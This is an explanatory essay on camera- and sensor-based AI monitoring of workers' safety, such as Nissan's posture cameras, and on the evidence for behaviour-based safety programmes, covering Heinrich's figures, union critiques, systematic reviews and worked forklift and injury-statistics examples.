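# AI safety monitoring of workers and the record of behaviour-based safety programmes

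## What AI safety monitoring and behaviour-based safety are

AI safety monitoring uses cameras or sensors with software that detects acts or conditions judged unsafe, such as a missing hard hat, a forklift passing too close to someone on foot, or a driver looking at a phone. Employers use it in factories, warehouses, ports and vehicle fleets. It resembles an older practice, behaviour-based safety, in which observers watch for a list of safe and unsafe acts at work, and workers receive feedback or rewards meant to change their behaviour.

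Nissan, for example, uses AI cameras to monitor how workers move at its vehicle plant in Canton, Mississippi, which employs 3,200 people according to PYMNTS's *Nissan Turns Factory AI Into a Comeback Strategy*. Carscoops' *Nissan's AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk* described the cameras in August 2026, drawing on a Business Insider report. The software locates a worker's joints, calculates the angles of the body, and flags when someone bends too far, stays in an awkward position too long or departs from the preferred sequence of the job. Nissan calls the preferred method the "golden cycle", which covers the order in which components go on, the time the operation should take and how the worker moves. Managers and engineers can investigate a flag and may then coach the worker, change which jobs the worker does or modify the workstation.

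Nissan first investigated the system for training and manufacturing efficiency, then discovered that it could identify harmful movements, according to Chi Amaechi, one of the company's process engineers. Nissan says the technology contributed to about $34 million in safety and health-related savings at Canton, the only Nissan plant to use it so far. The plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, is next in line to use it.

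Nissan could respond to one awkward bend by raising a parts bin or by talking to the worker about bending. Much of the dispute over these systems is about which response is more common. Employers considering such a system, and unions and regulators dealing with one, need to know whether it prevents injuries or mainly shifts the blame for them onto workers and adds surveillance. People have asked much the same question about behaviour-based safety for decades.

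### From video to action on a site

A case study in *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, from the European Union's agency for safety and health at work (EU-OSHA), gives a fairly full description of one product, made by an Irish company with 40 staff. The agency got most of its information from the developer, so the case study is more reliable about how the system works than about how effective it is.

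An employer probably already has a security camera where a warehouse walkway meets a forklift route. The Irish system connects to the existing camera network and processes and stores the video on site. Other vendors send footage to remote servers. Invisible AI, an American vendor that appears in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence could put jobs in jeopardy*, sells self-contained units with stereoscopic vision and their own processors, which don't need the factory's network.

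Next, a neural network trained on labelled images detects people and objects in the video, marking each with a box, a label (person, forklift, high-visibility vest) and a confidence score. Other software links the boxes from frame to frame to estimate speed and direction. To assess posture, the network places points on the shoulders, hips, knees and other joints. The angle between the hip-to-shoulder line and the vertical shows roughly how far the person is leaning. In 2022 the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, warned in *Using Computer Vision as a Risk Mitigation Tool* that grainy video greatly reduces the software's ability to detect protective equipment or track objects.

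The system needs a rule to classify what it has detected as unsafe. These rules are usually simple, such as flagging any moment when a person and a moving forklift come within two metres of each other, or when someone leans past 60 degrees for more than four seconds. The National Safety Council reviewed the products then on sale and found that vendors were adding simple distance rules to well-established detection methods and presenting the results as seemingly advanced insights. With the Irish product, the customer's health and safety department writes the rules and its IT department handles the technical side. Invisible AI's cameras instead scan a single correct cycle of a job, and the software flags later departures from it. These departures may or may not be dangerous, since a worker may leave the standard cycle because a part has jammed or because the cycle suits someone with longer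 arms.

Thresholds deserve more attention than they tend to get, because changing them changes the number of flags even when workers' behaviour stays the same. Widening the forklift rule from two metres to three, for example, produces more flags, with more false alarms and fewer misses.

When the conditions of a rule are met, the system stores an event with the time, the camera, the rule and usually a short video clip. The Irish developer says its product starts detecting events, on average, four to five weeks after the customer switches it on. A safety manager reviews the event log, discards false detections and judges the rest. This can be a lot of work in a large plant, and EU-OSHA lists information overload, fatigue and misreading of the data among the risks for the safety staff who do it.

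A dashboard totals the events, typically by place, time and type. The Irish product also has a "storyboard", where safety staff review an event together and set corrective actions. For the warehouse corner, the response might be a barrier, a new route for the forklifts, a reminder at the start of the shift, a talk with the driver, or no action.

### From trigger to coaching in a vehicle

Vehicle systems work similarly but use different hardware. Many use an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed and direction, and trigger an event when hard braking, a swerve or an impact pushes the reading over a set threshold. Others trigger events from camera footage. A road-facing camera can detect a short following distance or a drift out of the lane, and a driver-facing camera can detect closed eyes, a turned head or a phone in the hand.

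The device records continuously to a temporary buffer, so it can save footage from both before and after a trigger. It sends the clip to the employer or the vendor, where software or a human reviewer scores its severity. This review is needed because an accelerometer cannot distinguish a driver who braked late from one who braked well for a child in the road. If the score is high, a supervisor reviews the clip with the driver. The industry calls this conversation coaching, and it may take place days after the event. An in-cab alert, which is a tone or a spoken warning, comes within a second or two and needs no supervisor.

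### Warnings, maps and named records

If the forklift and the walker at the warehouse corner come within two metres of each other, the system can sound a buzzer or flash a light. This warns both people while they can still act, and the alert need not be reported to anyone else. The National Safety Council describes a gentler version, in which employees get a phone message about a spill or loose flooring.

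The system can also mark each event as a dot on a floor plan. If the dots cluster at one corner after a month, the safety manager has a good reason to move the walkway. This anonymous hazard map works just as well if the software blurs every face or deletes the video after counting the event. Some of the hazards it records, such as a ladder left in an aisle, don't involve a person.

The system can instead keep the clip in a form that can be traced to a particular worker, so that a supervisor can open it that afternoon or two years later. Some vendors offer facial recognition for this, though a supervisor who knows the crew hardly needs it to identify someone.

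One product can do all of these, and its settings and access rights determine which of them the employer gets. A claim that the system is anonymous therefore needs to be checked for each output. An EU-OSHA case study names anonymised data as one reason customers adopt the Irish product, but also lists "video evidence" among its benefits for safety specialists. The product can also distinguish people with permission to enter a restricted area from people without it, which requires some way to tell workers apart, even if only by vest colour.

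### The behaviour-based safety cycle

In *Behavioural Safety* (2010), a briefing for workplace representatives, the British trade union federation TUC explains how the older method, behaviour-based safety, works. The TUC thinks the method starts from a false premise, but its outline of the steps is similar to the one supporters give.

Organisers of a behaviour-based safety programme begin by listing critical behaviours, the acts they believe affect injuries most. Each behaviour needs a definition precise enough for two observers to record it the same way, such as "hands clear of the belt while it is moving" rather than "works carefully". Most lists concentrate on shop-floor workers, though some programmes also set target behaviours for supervisors and managers.

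An observer, often a co-worker, then watches someone at work and fills in a checklist of safe and at-risk behaviours, with the date, time and location. Afterwards, the observer praises what the worker did safely, goes through the unsafe acts one by one, and talks with the worker until they agree to try a suggested change. The observer also writes down the worker's comments and the reasons for the risky behaviour.

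The checklists go to a steering committee, which often includes worker representatives chosen by the union or management. The committee looks for trends in which behaviours occur and where, and sends recommendations to senior management for approval. The observers then repeat their rounds. Many programmes add rewards, such as a prize for a period without accidents, and some add penalties.

The TUC traces behaviour-based safety to the 1930s and the ideas of Herbert Heinrich, an insurance executive who attributed most injuries to workers' own errors, a claim that most safety practitioners now dispute. In Britain, the approach is most common in production industries, especially chemicals and energy. The TUC says most British schemes described as behaviour-based safety consist of training and other measures, with some attempt to change behaviour, so readers of an evaluation need to check what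 the programme did before drawing conclusions from its results.

### What automation changes

| Stage | Behaviour-based safety | AI safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is unsafe | Checklist of critical behaviours | Rules and thresholds in software |
| Observing | A co-worker or supervisor, now and then | Cameras or sensors, for as long as they are on |
| Recording | Behaviours, date, time, place and the worker's reasons | Time, place, rule and usually a clip |
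| Feedback | A conversation soon afterwards | An instant alert, later coaching, both or neither |
| Finding trends | A steering committee, often with worker representatives | Anyone with access to the dashboard |

Coverage is the most obvious difference. A human observer sees a small sample of the working month. Cameras run day and night and apply one standard to everybody, which EU-OSHA counts as an advantage over observers who vary and get tired. Cameras may also partly address an old TUC complaint that people behave differently under observation and take off their protective equipment once the observer has gone. But they detect only what is in view and covered by their rules. A system that checks for hard hats will not detect solvent vapour or a punishing shift pattern, and EU-OSHA warns that safety officers may concentrate on the risks the system highlights and neglect the others.

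A clip also lasts. Someone who was not there can replay it, months later, for a purpose that nobody mentioned when the cameras went up. The usual name for this is function creep: the use of data collected for safety for another purpose, such as discipline or productivity. (At Canton the movement was in the other direction, from efficiency to safety, but it was the same cameras.)

Behaviour-based safety programmes differ on whether the observation checklist records the worker's name, and many deliberately omit it. Video from an AI monitoring system can identify a worker by face and build, or through the rota, which lists who was at the workstation. In a vehicle, the dispatch record shows who was driving, even without a driver-facing camera.

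In behaviour-based safety, the observer passes the checklist to the committee. An event recorded by AI monitoring can reach supervisors, human resources staff and the vendor, depending on who has a login. It may also reach insurers, as the EU-OSHA case study lists "data-driven insurance" among the benefits for management. The same table, which leaves out safety benefits, lists only one benefit for workers, the preservation of their privacy.

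Automation also loses the worker's reasons. A clip can show a man climbing over a conveyor, but not that the proper crossing is 80 metres away and the pace of the line leaves no time to walk there. A reviewer can learn this by asking him, but the software does not require it.

### How widespread the systems are

There are few good figures on how many organisations use AI for health and safety, and much of what circulates comes from vendors. The best independent figure comes from *Landscape of artificial intelligence use for occupational health and safety practice* (Jetha, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 810 people with health and safety responsibilities in Ontario and British Columbia, Canada, in the summer of 2024. According to The Safety Mag's *Are safety leaders embracing artificial intelligence?*, 26% said their organisation used AI for health and safety, more than half said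 it did not, and 17% were unsure.

*Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (2025), a summary from the Institute for Work & Health, the research institute that ran the survey, reports that 22% of the organisations with AI for safety used it with cameras and sensors to monitor safety behaviours, and 27% used it to identify and eliminate hazards. Behaviour monitoring therefore works out to about 6% of the whole sample, or fewer than 50 respondents. The users were more often large organisations and ones where workers frequently face hazards. The researchers found no difference between industries.

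That 6% is a share of respondents in two provinces more than two years ago, and it has probably risen. In a 2026 American survey described in Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*, around 20% of nearly 1,100 safety leaders reported extensive use of AI in general, and another 62% reported moderate or limited use. But a software vendor co-produced the survey, and its questions also covered incident prediction and compliance work, so it doesn't show how many employers have cameras running.

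*OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025) reports on 25,688 telephone interviews with workers across the European Union in March and April 2025. A quarter of workers said that, to their knowledge, their organisation used digital technologies to supervise or monitor their work and behaviour. The share was 46% in Malta, 40% in Ireland and the Netherlands, and 14% in Czechia. The EU-wide share had hardly changed since 2022. The question covered any digital technology used for any purpose, including keystroke logging in an office, so effectively at most 25% of workers knew of AI safety monitoring at their organisation. When asked a narrower question about monitoring of heart rate, blood pressure, posture and the like, 7% said yes.

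In the same survey, Belli and De Keulenaer found that 18% of European workers reported digital monitoring of noise, dust, chemicals or gases where they worked, a smaller share than reported being digitally monitored themselves.

### Counting injuries and ranking remedies

A recordable injury is a work injury serious enough that the employer must enter it in the official log. In the United States that means, broadly, one that leads to death, time off, restricted duties, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. To compare sites of different sizes, safety managers turn the count into a rate:

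recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time people work in a year. The American injury rate fell from 8.9 in 1992 to 2.7 in 2020, a drop of nearly 70%, while the rate of preventable deaths at work fell by 17%, according to the National Safety Council. A lower injury rate is therefore weak evidence about fatal accidents.

At a rate of 2.7 recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, a warehouse with 50 staff would average one or two a year. That is far too few to show within a few months whether new cameras have helped, so employers use a proxy measure, counting alerts, unsafe acts or near misses instead of injuries. Proxies are frequent enough to give quick results, but they can change when the injury rate does not. If the forklift corner produced 200 events in March and 80 in June, drivers and pedestrians may have become more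 careful, but it may also be that trade was slack, someone raised the alert threshold, or people found a route that the camera does not cover.

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways to deal with a hazard, with removal first, then engineering controls, then rules, training and protective equipment. The TUC's version has eight levels, starting with elimination and substitution and ending with training and supervision, then protective equipment. An engineering control is a physical change, such as a guard or barrier, that protects people whatever they do. The TUC gives the example of fitting a guard to a guillotine and making sure the blade cannot move if anything is in the way, rather than teaching the operator to keep both hands clear.

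A camera removes no hazard on its own, so its place in this ranking depends on what the employer does with the events it records. A barrier at the forklift corner is an engineering control. A buzzer works only if someone reacts to it, and coaching works only if workers remember it weeks later when they are busy. EU-OSHA says the data can help employers redesign a workspace, and that the most effective control against contact with moving machinery is a layout in which workers don't need to approach it. Its customer examples describe more modest changes. A British retailer revised its induction and training programme after reviewing its events, and an Irish shipping group ran a series of safety campaigns after learning that its port cranes posed a significant risk.

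## Deciding whether to fix the hazard or watch the worker

The warehouse with the dangerous forklift corner could put up a barrier or try to make drivers and walkers more careful. The argument for changing behaviour is that most injuries follow an unsafe act, and that observers can reduce injuries by spotting such acts and giving feedback that makes them rarer. Behaviour programmes are also convenient. Geller, Boyce and colleagues (1998), in *Researching Behavior-Based Safety*, note that people with little professional training can run them, and that they reach people where the problem occurs.

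An employer could accept part of this argument and still be wrong to buy the cameras. For instance, feedback may well get more people to wear hard hats, but that may do little to prevent serious injuries in a building where they come from forklifts.

### Heinrich's 88%

Nancy Lessin, then a union safety coordinator in Massachusetts, wrote in *Behavioural safety schemes* (2002) that consultants who sell behaviour-based safety say unsafe acts cause between 80% and 96% of injuries. Such figures go back to Herbert Heinrich, whose 1931 book attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts, 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2% to unpreventable causes.

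Heinrich used about 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. The TUC says the accident reports blamed the worker in 73% of cases, and that Heinrich personally moved another 15% into that category. Supervisors had written the reports, and UE, the American electrical workers' union, doubts in *Blame the Worker or Fix the Safety Hazard?* that a supervisor who blamed faulty equipment would have kept their job.

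Nobody can now check Heinrich's data. The safety engineer Fred Manuele reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that attempts to find the original research failed. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, said he and his co-author had to rely entirely on the earlier editions. It is therefore unclear how Heinrich gathered the information, how good it was, or why the extra 15% changed category.

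Heinrich's method of counting would be a problem even if the files were found. He advised investigators to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause", which gives each accident a single cause. If a worker puts a hand into an unguarded machine, the accident counts as either an unsafe act or an unsafe condition, but not both, so the percentages have to add up to 100.

Other investigators allowed an accident to have several causes. Manuele cites a study of 91,773 injury cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, in which hazardous mechanical or physical conditions contributed to 92% of nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts to 93%. These add up to 185%, so at least 85% of the nonfatal injuries involved both. An unsafe act probably precedes most injuries, but so does a hazard, and the 88% figure gives an employer no reason to address the act first.

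Critics of behaviour-based safety also cite percentages, which deserve the same suspicion. The TUC cites an estimate by the HSE, Britain's safety regulator, that management failures cause 70% of workplace deaths and injuries. Manuele prefers a rule from the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker, and says he reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,700 incident reports. If most accidents have several causes, these numbers mainly reflect which cause the person classifying them thought most important.

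Some of the criticism of Heinrich is unfair. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a master's thesis on Heinrich's work and its critics, Busch (2019) found that modern safety writers attribute claims to him that his texts don't support. Heinrich wrote, in a passage Manuele quotes, that the "chief burden" of preventing accidents rests on the employer. Some people who work on behaviour and safety have dropped the 88% figure. In *A message that kills cultures*, the psychologist Timothy Ludwig (2011) wrote that he was tired of hearing it because it encourages people to blame the worker.

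### Hopkins on what observers miss

In *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes the fallacy of mono-causality, the belief that an accident has one main cause. His example is a worker who fell on a steep staircase. Company policy required him to hold the handrail, but he had tools in both hands. He could have made two trips, but his supervisor wanted the job done quickly. The stairs were also far steeper than a building code would allow in a house, because the designers had not thought about the hazard and the regulator was not enforcing the rules. A change at any of these points might have prevented the fall, but a behaviour programme would try to get the worker to use the handrail.

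Hopkins thinks workers feel blamed by programmes that promise not to blame anyone because people tend to place blame wherever they stop looking for causes. If an investigation stops at a man's failure to hold the handrail, he is blamed for his fall, whatever the organisers intended. AI monitoring makes it easy to stop there, since a video clip shows the act but not the reasons for it.

Behaviour programmes usually select acts that are easy to see and common enough to count, such as wearing ear protection. Hopkins argues that this leaves out many of the acts that matter most. Workers under pressure to restart a jammed machine may reach into it, but jams are rare, so an observer probably won't be there to see it. A casual observer also can't tell whether a crew has properly isolated equipment before working on it. At the Longford gas plant near Melbourne in 1998, workers set off an explosion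 by trying to restart a pump, and neither they, their supervisors nor the plant manager knew that this was dangerous. Some disasters involve no unsafe act by front-line workers. Eleven men died in the Moura mine in Queensland in 1994 because managers sent them underground while explosive gas was building up.

Cameras solve part of this problem because they can detect the rare jam. But nobody at Longford could have written a rule against restarting the pump.

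Hopkins concludes that observation is likely to do the most good when workers observe managers, whose spending decisions, priorities and example affect everyone else's safety. He borrows some measures from the researchers Fleming and Lardner. Employers could count the weekly safety conversations that staff rate as positive on anonymous cards, or the safety concerns for which managers agree an action and a completion date within 12 working hours. Shell's British exploration business had staff appraise all its managers on their commitment to safety. Hopkins admits that such measures miss decisions like NASA's launch of the Challenger space shuttle against engineers' advice.

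Most AI monitoring tracks workers, but its records could also be used to assess managers. For example, the event log could show how many days passed between the first cluster of events at the forklift corner and a physical change there.

Hopkins thinks behaviour programmes can be useful. Getting people to hold the handrail could prevent some falls even if nobody repairs the stairs. Drawing on other researchers' reviews, he says the programmes sometimes reduce accidents and sometimes don't, and that the crucial difference is whether workers and managers trust each other. On this view, an employer whose workers expect the cameras to be used against them should deal with the distrust first.

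### What 100 studies found

It is also uncertain how far reducing unsafe acts will reduce injuries, especially serious ones. Heinrich reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury, a ratio that safety managers often draw as a triangle. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) explains that users of the triangle commonly assume minor and severe events have similar causes. Manuele calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same degree. The American figures fit his view, since recorded injuries have fallen much faster than deaths.

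The broadest comparison of ways to prevent injuries is a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes reviews of social programmes. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) covers 100 studies of 120 interventions, drawn from a search for studies up to July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared changes in a treated group with changes in an untreated one, and 54 used repeated measurements over time.

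They expressed many results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of injury with and without the intervention. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means that the odds were halved. The 95% interval shows the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and if it includes 1 the study has not clearly shown a difference. These are some of the review's results:

| Intervention | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
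|---|---|
| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws, West Virginia loggers | 0.27 (0.14–0.52) |
| Training and site visits, West Virginia loggers | 1.00 (0.44–2.27) |
| Safer case cutter, young workers | 0.51 (0.19–1.37) |
| Training in using case cutters, young workers | 0.91 (0.39–2.12) |
| Back-safety training with individual coaching, US postal workers | 1.11 (0.90–1.37) |
| Group goals and feedback, building site | 1.13 (0.23–5.57) |
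| Driver training, Swedish telephone company | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |
| Drivers' group discussions, same company | 0.53 (0.36–0.77) |
| Changing how supervisors manage safety, industrial plant | 0.25 (0.11–0.58) |

The two logging studies make the most useful comparison because they took place in the same state. Machines that replaced some of the chainsaw work cut the odds of injury by almost three-quarters, while training and site visits made no measurable difference. The case-cutter results follow the same pattern, but that study was too small to be sure of either result.

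Dyreborg and colleagues found in their review that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches. Two studies that compared changes in treated and untreated groups, with follow-up of up to a year, gave a combined odds ratio of 0.28 (0.10–0.75). A randomised trial of safer needles over a similar period gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.29–1.83), which does not show a clear difference. Measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation generally worked better than those aimed at individuals, and combinations tended to work better when they included an engineering control.

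The reviewers emphasised whether a control works without depending on a worker's "decision-to-use" it. In two studies where hospitals introduced safer needles and similar devices and removed the old ones, needlestick injuries fell by 80% and 51%. In a Texas hospital where staff could still get the old devices, injuries fell by 22%. The pattern is plausible, but the wider evidence for it is mixed. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, the combined odds ratio was practically the same for controls that needed a worker's action (0.55) and controls that didn't (0.58).

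The results for behavioural approaches were much weaker. The reviewers found moderate evidence that individual feedback or coaching has little or no effect, although the review gives different follow-up periods for this finding in different places. They put many of the classic behaviour-based safety studies in a separate category, goal setting and feedback for groups, where they found limited evidence of no effect. Five of the seven studies in that category were of low quality.

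The finding of "no effect" is more informative in the study of 4,000 postal workers, because its interval rules out a fall of more than about 10% in the odds of injury. The building-site study was so small that its result is compatible with anything from a large fall in accidents to a fivefold rise.

Some attempts to change behaviour worked. Drivers at the Swedish telephone company had fewer accidents after nearly eight hours of practical training, and also after three one-hour group discussions. The reviewers thought the company's agreement to follow up measures the drivers suggested in those discussions might have contributed. In a Norwegian metalworking plant, eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours after the employer made eye protection compulsory, with dismissal after two warnings, and the reduction lasted ten years. This behavioural rule was harshly enforced, but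 it addressed one hazard with one piece of equipment known to protect against it. The reviewers observed that the less effective behavioural programmes often tried to prevent all injuries at once without dealing with specific hazards.

Dov Zohar's supervisor study supports Hopkins's advice to look at management. Zohar changed how supervisors managed safety, and minor injuries among their workers fell sharply. But the study covered a single plant, with 18 supervisors in each group, and counted only minor injuries.

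Dyreborg and colleagues rated 42% of the evaluations in their review as low quality. Much of the evidence on engineering controls comes from hospitals, particularly on needles, and they found no studies of such controls in construction. They could not assess whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. They also excluded 85 studies that only compared one group before and after a change, a design common in the evaluations that supporters of behaviour-based safety cite. The search ended before most AI monitoring existed, and the review excluded repetitive strain injuries, so it offers little evidence about posture cameras like Nissan's. The review gives employers good reason to try physical changes first, but it doesn't show how well cameras work.

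### The unions' case and the reply

Unions reached much the same order of priorities by different reasoning. The TUC and *Behaviour Based Safety Programs*, a fact sheet from the Canadian union Unifor, both start from the point that every work injury requires exposure to a hazard. If the hazard is removed, nobody needs to behave carefully around it. *Hazards of Behavior-Based Safety*, from the Teamsters, an American transport union, adds that behaviour programmes invert the hierarchy of controls, because their lists of critical behaviours typically feature protective equipment and safety procedures, the least reliable forms of protection.

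UE gives the example of a woman who lifts 50-pound boxes 20 or 30 times a day. She usually lifts correctly but sometimes just bends over, and after several years her back hurts. A behaviour programme would retrain her and then discipline her for lifting wrongly, whereas UE would install a hoist or redesign the job. A posture camera could count every bad lift without leading the employer to install a hoist.

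Unions also argue that the unsafe act may be what the job really requires. Lessin describes an industrial laundry in Massachusetts that trained its workers in three languages never to put their hands into a jammed machine. They were supposed to call maintenance, but the laundry had cut its maintenance staff, and help took twenty minutes to two hours to arrive. The lost production counted against the worker's daily quota, and workers who missed the quota could lose their jobs. So they cleared the jams by hand, and management blamed them when they got hurt. The Teamsters accuse employers of using behaviour programmes to avoid dealing with the risks of faster lines, extra duties and compulsory overtime.

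Unions object that prizes and discipline encourage workers to hide injuries, so a programme can appear to succeed while people are still getting hurt.

Unions differ on what they would accept. Unifor refuses to support participation in behaviour-based programmes. UE would accept rewards for workers who point out unsafe conditions. The TUC strongly supports training and reinforcing safe ways of working, provided the employer has controlled the hazards first.

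I find the laundry case more persuasive than the general claim about hazards. That claim is true, but it doesn't show that an employer can remove every hazard.

A delivery driver works among other people's cars. The Teamsters say that behaviour programmes make exposure to serious hazards more likely, but their fact sheet gives no injury data to support this.

Defenders of the method, such as Scott Geller and the consultant Tom Krause, reply that a good programme also finds hazards and gets them fixed. An observer who asks a worker why he climbed over the conveyor may learn that there is no crossing nearby. Oliver Wirth, a psychologist at NIOSH, the American government's workplace safety research institute, told Greene in *Behavior-based safety* that the method is one tool in a comprehensive programme and not a replacement for other controls. EHS Today's *Unions and Behavior-Based Safety*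 likewise says the method works best when it supplements traditional safety work, and warns managers against using it to save money on repairs.

Some, but not all, behaviour-based safety programmes focus on workers' behaviour instead of fixing hazards. Hopkins quotes a behavioural safety manual that tells observers not to address physical workplace conditions, partly because managers might resent the interference. An employer or union can check which kind of programme it has by counting how many observations or camera events over a few months led to a repair or a new layout, and how many led only to a conversation.

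### A joint programme at a post office

*Unions & behavior-based safety* (Winn, Frederick and Church, 1999) describes a programme that a union helped design and run. It began in December 1997 among 61 letter carriers at the post office in Morgantown, West Virginia. An earlier attempt there had failed. It had unclear goals and poor training, and it observed only union workers.

This time, management and the union agreed that carriers would not be disciplined for an unsafe act seen by a fellow carrier, unless the police issued a traffic citation. The union steward thought the issue of discipline alone could have stopped the programme before it started. Carriers watched one another drive and deliver mail, and gave feedback in conversation or on cards. Supervisors stepped back within three months, and after a few months the carriers began observing managers too, including whether they enforced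 safety rules when this slowed production. The branch already let carriers act on hazards directly by stopping deliveries to customers who would not fix dangerous steps or restrain their dogs.

Reportable accidents fell to 20, from 24 in the same period a year earlier, and vehicle crashes fell from five to two. Changes this small could easily be due to chance, and there was no comparison group. Winn and colleagues also report a fall from 24 to 5 after removing insignificant incidents, but they appear to have removed them only from the later period, which would make the comparison meaningless. Church, a co-author, was also a manager who had drafted the programme. The study is decent evidence that a union and an employer can run such a programme together, but we can learn very little from it about injuries.

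### Forklifts and pedestrians

Suppose the camera at the warehouse corner records a forklift and a pedestrian coming within two metres of each other 80 times in a month. The employer is considering a barrier, speed limiters on the forklifts, a proximity alert, and a monthly score for each driver.

A barrier keeps people and forklifts apart even when the driver is tired or the pedestrian is new, so it comes closest to the controls that Dyreborg and colleagues found most effective. But it takes up floor space, and people still need somewhere to cross. If the crossing is far from where they want to go, some will walk round the barrier.

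A speed limiter leaves people and forklifts in the same space but gives everyone more time. The distance a forklift needs to stop is roughly:

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

If the driver takes one second to react and the forklift slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 6.1 metres to stop from 12 km/h and about 2.4 metres from 6 km/h. Actual distances depend on the forklift, its load and the floor.

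By the same arithmetic, if the alert sounds when the forklift is two metres from someone in its path, the driver can't stop in time at either speed, though the pedestrian might jump clear. At 12 km/h the alert would have to sound more than six metres away, which in a busy aisle could cause so many alarms that people start to ignore them. An alert that also slows the forklift automatically would depend less on anyone's reactions.

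Driver scores do nothing at the moment of danger and work only if a later conversation changes how someone drives. They can also easily pick out the wrong person. Hopkins makes this point about schemes that discipline workers who have had several injuries. If 1,000 workers with equal risk have about 200 injuries in a year, chance alone would leave about 819 with none, 164 with one, 16 with two and one with three. The worker with three looks accident-prone but is no more careless than the rest.

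If 20 equally careful drivers at the warehouse share the 80 events, they average four each, but by chance about one driver would have eight or more and about two would have one or none. Differences in routes and hours spread the scores further. Before singling anyone out, the employer should check that the differences between drivers are larger than chance would produce, that they persist, and that they don't just reflect who drives past the corner most often.

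The same camera data can lead a manager to fix the hazard or to watch the worker. Suppose 50 of the 80 events happen between two and four in the afternoon, when deliveries arrive as the day shift is leaving. A manager who sorts the events by hour will see this and can move the deliveries, which costs little and removes much of the conflict. If the manager sorts them by driver instead, the person who unloads the afternoon lorries will probably top the list, and the manager may coach that driver about a problem caused by the timetable.

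At this corner, it makes sense to change the delivery times and the walking route, then put in a barrier, then limit the forklifts' speed, and then see what risk remains. Throughout, the camera can show where people cross and whether they have started walking round the barrier, with every face blurred. Coaching makes more sense when a specific act is clearly linked to injury, the worker can realistically avoid it, and no physical change would deal with it. An example is a forklift driver who keeps looking at a phone, unless the warehouse sends out its orders by phone.

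## Reading the injury record of behaviour-based safety

Most published evaluations of behaviour-based safety that count injuries found fewer after the programme began. This evidence is limited because nearly all of these evaluations compare a site only with its own past. They also count the injuries that workers reported, which may differ from those that happened.

### Thirteen studies that all found a fall

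In 2006, Tuncel, Lotlikar and colleagues published a meta-analysis of behaviour-based safety programmes, statistically combining the results of separate studies. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British research centre, later summarised and criticised it. Tuncel and colleagues searched for studies published in English up to January 2004 and found 13 with usable injury data. Manufacturing was the most common setting, and others included shipyards, mines, construction sites and a bakery. Every programme included safety training, and all but one gave workers some form of feedback.

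For each study, they compared the injuries after the programme started with the number to expect if the earlier rate had continued:

ratio = injuries observed ÷ injuries expected

A ratio of 1 means no change. The 13 ratios ranged from 0.13 (a fall of 87%) to 0.98 (a fall of 2%). Eight of the falls were statistically significant.

Luck alone is a poor explanation for injuries falling in all thirteen cases. If the programmes did nothing and injuries at each site were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 8,192 tries. But factors other than the programmes could have lowered all the ratios. Twelve of the studies had no control group, so the programme's effect cannot be separated from that of new machinery or a drop in orders. Injury rates were also falling generally. The American rate fell by an average of about 4% a year from 1992 to 2020, so a workplace that kept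 up with the average would have had about 19% fewer injuries after five years.

The thirteenth study did have a control group, but Tuncel and colleagues used only the figures for the workers who got the programme. Their combined result therefore includes no comparison with workers outside the programme.

Failed programmes may also be missing from the list. Managers and consultants have little reason to write up a programme that changed nothing, and the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination points out that the review made no attempt to minimise this bias.

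Two reviewers scored each study on 43 points of method. The overall scores ran from 0.19 to 0.46, which the summary describes as poor to "marginal" quality. Typical faults were failing to account for other influences on injuries, dropouts, or differences in length of follow-up. Tuncel and colleagues advised caution about their results.

The published summary gives a pooled ratio of 0.61 for all 13 studies, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.97. This must be an error, because an estimate has to lie inside its own interval. The fall was 39% if the estimate is right, but if the interval is right, the estimate should be near 0.84, a fall of 16%. Neither figure is safe to quote without checking the original paper.

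Even a correct average would be of limited use, because the studies disagreed so much. A standard measure of disagreement, called I², estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond what chance would produce. It uses a statistic, Q, which was 278.4 here, and the number of studies minus one:

I² = (278.4 − 12) ÷ 278.4 ≈ 96%

The programmes lasted from nine weeks to 12 years and took place in very different industries, so an employer could not expect any particular site to get the average result.

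### How a bad year flatters a new programme

An employer is most likely to look for a new safety programme after an unusually bad year. Injuries would probably fall the next year anyway, because the bad year was partly due to bad luck, which seldom repeats. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a plant has 9, 11, 8 and 12 recordable injuries in four successive years, then 15 in the fifth. Management starts a behaviour-based safety programme, and the plant has 10 injuries in the following year. The size of the improvement depends on the choice of baseline:

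| Baseline | Injuries a year | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|
| The bad year alone | 15 | 33% |
| All five earlier years | 11 | 9% |
| The four years before the bad one | 10 | None |

The danger at this plant may not have changed, even though the consultant can truthfully report that injuries fell by a third in the programme's first year.

The effect persists in an evaluation of many sites if they all started the programme after a bad year. Suppose 100 identical plants each have a long-run average of 10 injuries a year. In any one year, chance would give about eight of them 15 injuries or more, and those eight would average about 16. The next year they would average 10 again, a fall of 38%, even without a safety programme.

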